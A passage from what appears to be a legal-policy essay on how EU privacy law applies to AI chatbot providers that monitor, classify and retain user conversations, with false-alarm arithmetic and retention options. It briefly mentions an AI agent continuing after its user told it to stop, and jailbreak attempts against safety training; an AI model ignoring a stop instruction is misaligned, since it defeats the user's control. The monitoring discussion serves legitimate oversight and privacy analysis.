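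- The authorities may use the system only against terrorism and against serious crime that has an objective link to air travel.
- States may cover all flights within the EU only when they face a genuine terrorist threat, and otherwise only selected routes.
- A person must check every match before the authorities act on it.
- After six months, the authorities may keep only the data of passengers for whom there is objective evidence of a risk.

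The Court cited figures showing that in 2018 and 2019 the human check cleared at least five out of six people whom the software had flagged. It made the system's lawfulness depend on that check working properly, but did not conclude that the screening was useless.

The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention, because the directive required criteria fixed in advance. It added that if nobody could explain why a program had flagged a passenger, the passenger could not effectively challenge the result in court.

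Applied to chatbots, this reasoning still allows some machine learning. A classifier that staff train, test and then leave unchanged until the next approved version has fixed criteria, even if they are hard to put into words, unlike one that continually retrains itself on its own flags. The concern about explanations also applies to a company that closes accounts, so a reviewer should be able to explain a closure by what the user wrote, rather than by citing a classifier score.

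### Do the surveillance rulings bind a company?

The Charter is addressed to EU institutions and to member states when they implement EU law. *Ligue des droits humains* and the phone records cases, *Digital Rights Ireland* and *Tele2*, were about laws that made companies collect or hand over data. A provider that monitors users on its own initiative is therefore not directly bound by the detailed requirements in those judgments, such as approval by a court before anyone looks at the data.

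The rulings still matter because courts interpret the GDPR in the light of the Charter. In Recital 8 of the July regulation, EU lawmakers likewise call voluntary scanning an interference with the privacy of all users and apply the Charter's conditions, including necessity. So a company should expect a court to ask the questions from the surveillance cases, such as how many people who are not under suspicion the measure covers, but to give the company more latitude.

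There is no such room if a law orders the monitoring, because the state is then responsible for the interference. The law is less clear when the police informally encourage a company to look for something. Under the *Meta* judgment, a private company cannot claim helping the police as its own legitimate interest, and if it acts at their direction, it is natural to apply the stricter standards for states.

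A chatbot provider that may be liable for what people do with its product has its own commercial reason to prevent harmful uses, and this is a legitimate interest in the sense of the *Meta* judgment. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 over a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

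Because of the gap between the two sets of rules, the police may get data from a company's voluntary archive that a state could hardly order the company to store. Governments do request such content, as the 146 requests show. That number is small relative to OpenAI's user base, but the balancing step should include the possibility of police access because it is a foreseeable consequence of storage that users cannot control.

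### A million conversations

Suppose a provider handles a million conversations a day, and 100 of them are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- dangerous conversations flagged: 95% of 100 = 95
- harmless conversations flagged: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999

The classifier flags 10,094 conversations, and fewer than one in 100 of these is dangerous. Harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

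The 9,999 are unlikely to be a random selection of users. They will include novelists, history students, people with frightening thoughts they would never act on, and victims describing what somebody did to them. If staff spend five minutes on each flagged conversation, the reading will take about 840 hours a day, which is full-time work for 105 people.

In the necessity step of the assessment, the provider has to ask whether people need to read all 10,094 conversations. In the balancing step, it has to weigh reading the other 9,999 against the benefit of finding the 95.

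#### Adding a second automated stage

The provider could run a slower and more capable model on the flagged conversations before anyone reads them. If that model kept 90 of the 95 dangerous conversations and cleared 95% of the false alarms, staff would read 590 conversations in about 49 hours, and 15% of them would be dangerous. That share is close to the one in six or fewer in the air passenger case.

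The second stage misses five dangerous conversations that the first had caught. A provider could therefore argue that the two-stage system is not "just as effective" and that staff should read everything the first stage flags. It would first have to show that 105 people reading harmless conversations all day would notice those five. If they would, the provider passes the ordinary necessity test, but in the balancing test it must still justify reading about 1,900 more harmless conversations for each additional dangerous one. That may be defensible to prevent an imminent killing, but not to catch spam or minor fraud.

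These figures depend on the second model not repeating the first one's mistakes. If both models react to the same violent vocabulary, both will flag a crime novel, and false alarms will fall by much less than 95%. The provider can measure the actual reduction by having staff review a small random sample of the conversations that the second model cleared or kept flagged.

#### Keeping less for a shorter time

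The number of innocent people in the archive depends on how long the provider keeps their conversations. These are the totals once each policy has run for its full period, assuming staff recognise all the false alarms.

| What the provider keeps | Conversations stored | Of which harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the classifier flags, for two years | 7.4 million | 7.3 million |
| Everything that passes the second stage, for two years | 430,000 | 365,000 |
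| Cases that staff confirm, for 12 months, and the rest for a week | 36,000 | 3,500 |

The last policy still serves the purpose. The provider can close accounts, answer appeals and respond to the police in confirmed cases, and it loses only conversations in which its own staff found nothing. It would struggle to explain why it needs the other 7.3 million. The risk that a cleared user may later turn out to be dangerous applies to every user, so relying on it would justify keeping everything.

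#### Counting instead of reading

To find out whether a new kind of fraud is spreading, a provider does not need to know who is asking about it. A program can summarise conversations, group similar ones and show staff only groups above a minimum size. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in 2024. The program still processes personal data, so the GDPR applies, but no person reads the conversations.

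Providers can use aggregate analysis instead of a stored archive to spot trends and to do much of the monitoring that the AI Act and the code of practice require. They still need individual records to close an account or warn a potential victim, but these purposes require far fewer conversations. A provider that justifies its archive by both kinds of purpose should therefore separate them.

#### Training classifiers on invented conversations

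Developers can train some classifiers without users' conversations. In early 2025 Anthropic published tests of classifiers trained on prompts and answers that a model had written from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, mainly about chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safety training from 86% to 4.4%, and refusals of real users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

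This result makes it hard to claim that such a classifier needs real conversations for training. It is weaker evidence about recognising a person who is becoming violent, because the warning signs develop over time and depend on how people really talk, which a model may imitate badly. A provider would have to train a classifier on invented conversations and test it on real ones from volunteers. Some people in distress would volunteer, but hardly anybody planning an attack would, so confirmed cases from past investigations may be the only real examples of attack planning. The provider could argue for using those few cases but not the false alarms.

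### The case for keeping long records

The best argument for collecting more data is that some serious harms cannot be seen in a single conversation. OpenAI wrote in its April 2026 safety statement that a message may seem harmless until one sees the pattern across several conversations. In its August safety statement, it added that an AI agent, which carries out long tasks by itself, may drift from what its user wants, for example by continuing after the user has told it to stop. Some providers of the most capable models have required customers to let them keep sensitive content for these reasons.

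The argument is sound within limits, and it can even favour innocent users. With a 1% false alarm rate per conversation, a harmless user who has 20 conversations has about one chance in 1,000 of being flagged three or more times. A provider that waits for a third flag would therefore bother far fewer harmless users than one that reacts to the first. But this calculation needs only the dates and categories of the flags, not the text of the conversations. It also assumes that the errors are independent, which is wrong for the novelist, whom the classifier may flag every day. A person or a program has to read what she wrote to distinguish her from a dangerous user.

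Safety monitoring across related interactions need not give staff access to stored content. OpenAI's August statement describes a system called Private Safety Processing, which automatically looks for patterns across such interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with encryption keys that only the customer controls. OpenAI receives a signal with the type and severity of the risk, and its staff cannot see the content even if the system flags it. The company was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin rolling it out in September.

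OpenAI offers this to businesses but gives users of its consumer chatbot less. The difference is partly justified, because a business can investigate an alert about its own employees and decide whether to share more, while a consumer who is planning violence can't be relied on to do the same. A person also has to read the conversation before anyone calls the police. This justifies letting staff open the few cases with a serious signal, but not giving them access to everyone's history. A provider that has made the business system work has shown that a less intrusive alternative exists.

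Agents are an easier case because the provider needs to monitor the software rather than the user. A log of the commands an agent ran, the files it changed and any instructions to stop will usually show whether it exceeded its authority. The provider can keep this log without keeping everything the user discussed with the agent.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting supports wider data collection less than it seems to. According to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police to an account that the company had banned the previous June. OpenAI had therefore found the account using the data it already had. It failed in deciding whom to tell, and keeping longer records of every other user would not have changed that. The province has also complained that OpenAI refuses to share the attacker's chat history, which is a reason to preserve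 the records of confirmed cases and to settle who may see them.
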